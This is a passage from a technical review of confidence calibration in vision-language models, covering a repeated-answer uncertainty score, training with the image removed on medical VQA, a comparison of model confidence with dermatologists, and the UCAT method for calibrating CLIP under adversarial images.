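To get h, the model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one. The score combines how much the answers vary in meaning within each group. The table shows the effect on AUROC for open-ended questions.

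| Model | Stated confidence | Stated, with h | Agreement | Agreement, with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.0% | 77.1% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.4% | 74.2% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 60.3% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 72.5% |

Stated confidence improved the most, but h requires 20 extra answers. With that many answers, a user could also measure agreement, and agreement alone did slightly better than stated confidence with h on InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT. Adding h clearly beat both simpler scores only on Qwen3-VL. On questions with fixed answers, h helped less consistently, and the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" was a better second input. About 100 to 200 labelled examples were enough to fit the formula.

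### Training with the image removed

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained models to lower their stated confidence when they lose useful evidence. They made four versions of each multiple-choice question by combining the original image or a black rectangle with the original answer options or a new set. For each version, they sampled ten answers and recorded the share p that were right. If accuracy falls from 80% to 30% without the image, confidence should fall by 50 points. (Training on pairs of clean and corrupted images, by contrast, had used a drop set in advance.)

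The loss has four parts:

L = λ L_Brier + (1 − λ) L_anchor + α L_align + β L_KL

For a stated confidence c, the first three are

L_Brier = (c − p)²

L_anchor = (c − 0.5)²

L_align = [(c₁ − c₂) − (p₁ − p₂)]²

where 1 and 2 are two versions of the same question. Training averages the first two over the model's probabilities for each possible confidence score and uses the expected confidence in the third. L_KL keeps the token probabilities of the reasoning and answer close to those of the original model.

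The table shows results for MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, after training on questions from OmniMedVQA.

| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 62.8% | 92.6% |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 53.3% | 64.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 65.6% | 18.4% | 48.6% | 51.4% |

Average ECE fell from 41.6% to 15.5%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the anchor term pulls every confidence towards 50%. For MedGemma, λ was 0.2, so the sum of the first two terms is lowest at c = 0.2p + 0.4. Confidence should therefore stay between 40% and 60% unless the alignment term outweighs them. This would explain why ECE rose on OmniMedVQA, where the model was usually right. Stating 50% for every answer would give an average ECE of 20.3% at the same accuracies, lower than the 28.0% of the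 best rival method.

The gain in AUROC is stronger evidence that the model learned to give wrong answers lower confidence, since a constant confidence would score 50%. The alignment term contributed to this gain, as removing it lowered the AUROC of another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 88.4% to 83.5% on OmniMedVQA. On the difficult questions of MedXpertQA, though, neither this method nor those it was compared with ranked answers much better than chance.

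### Comparison with dermatologists

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with dermatologists' diagnoses. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each gave up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counted as agreeing with the dermatologists if at least one of three had also listed it.

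At the highest confidence rating, agreement was 67% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o mini, with Claude in between. Agreement rose with confidence, so the ratings gave some indication of which diagnoses were more plausible. But the models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged just over 4 and hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Across 318 cases, its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many that dermatologists find difficult.

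A model that disagrees with dermatologists is not always wrong. On a subset of 78 harder cases, one dermatologist's first diagnosis appeared on the lists of two colleagues only 58% of the time. The cases that are hard for a model may also differ from those that are hard for a doctor, so the low correlations don't directly show how well confidence predicts wrong diagnoses. Confirmed diagnoses would allow a better test. Dolphin and Knowles also left out the companies' most expensive models, which might do better.

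### Adversarial images

An adversarial image looks normal to a person, but someone has changed its pixels slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes often make CLIP more confident as well as less accurate. The paper's method, UCAT, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to prevent this.

UCAT treats CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution. An ordinary classifier gives one set of class probabilities π, while a Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each possible set is. It has a positive number α_k for each class, and its density is proportional to

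Π_k π_k^(α_k − 1)

The average probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α values and measures the total evidence. With two classes, values of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give an average of 50% for each class. But the standard deviation of the probability is 22 percentage points for (2, 2) and only 2.5 for (200, 200), which has more evidence.

UCAT calculates these values from the cosine similarity s_k between the image and each class name:

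α_k = exp[(s_k + 1) / 0.07]

For similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 with "dog", "wolf" and "fox", the average probabilities are 47%, 30% and 23%, whereas CLIP's usual softmax gives "dog" 95%. UCAT measures epistemic uncertainty as C/(α₀ + C), where C is the number of classes. In this example, α₀ is about 250 million, so the epistemic uncertainty is about one in 80 million. Such values may help rank images by uncertainty, but they can't be read as probabilities of error.

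During training, UCAT compares each clean image with an attacked copy:

L = L_CE(attacked) + λ KL(Dir(α_attacked) ‖ Dir(α_clean))

The first term trains the model to classify the attacked copy correctly. The second penalises differences between the two Dirichlet distributions, including differences in total evidence, which a comparison of softmax outputs would not detect.

The table shows average accuracy on 16 datasets after training on small ImageNet photographs. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR are earlier ways to make CLIP resist attacks.

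| Model | Clean images | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% |

UCAT resists attacks only slightly better than TGA-ZSR. It is more accurate on clean images, but still ten points below the original CLIP. The Dirichlet term seems to matter, since aligning the softmax probabilities instead gave 45.1% accuracy on clean images and 28.8% under the stronger attack. However, UCAT's formula also makes the class probabilities much softer. A comparison with equally soft softmax probabilities would show how much the evidence contributes.

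Under a strong attack, UCAT also had a lower calibration error (ECE) than the earlier methods, and its uncertainty scores detected errors better. On clean images, it was less certain than the original CLIP, which is appropriate because it was also less accurate.

However, the alignment target is not quite right for calibration. UCAT's accuracy is 54.2% on clean images and 32.2% under the standard attack. If the two Dirichlet distributions matched perfectly, confidence would be the same in both cases, so a model that was well calibrated on clean images would be overconfident by 22 points under attack. Alignment can stop an attack from raising confidence, but it does not train the model to lower its confidence to match its lower accuracy. A target based on measured accuracy, as in the training with black images, would address this more directly.

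UCAT was also weak on images unlike CLIP's usual photographs. Under the standard attack, it classified 3.0% of satellite images correctly, compared with 11.9% for TeCoA. On tissue samples with two possible labels, it scored 30.4% and TeCoA 46.9%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor original representations of these images, which leave little useful structure for alignment to preserve. Even without an attack, the original CLIP classified only 52.1% of the tissue samples correctly, barely better than guessing.
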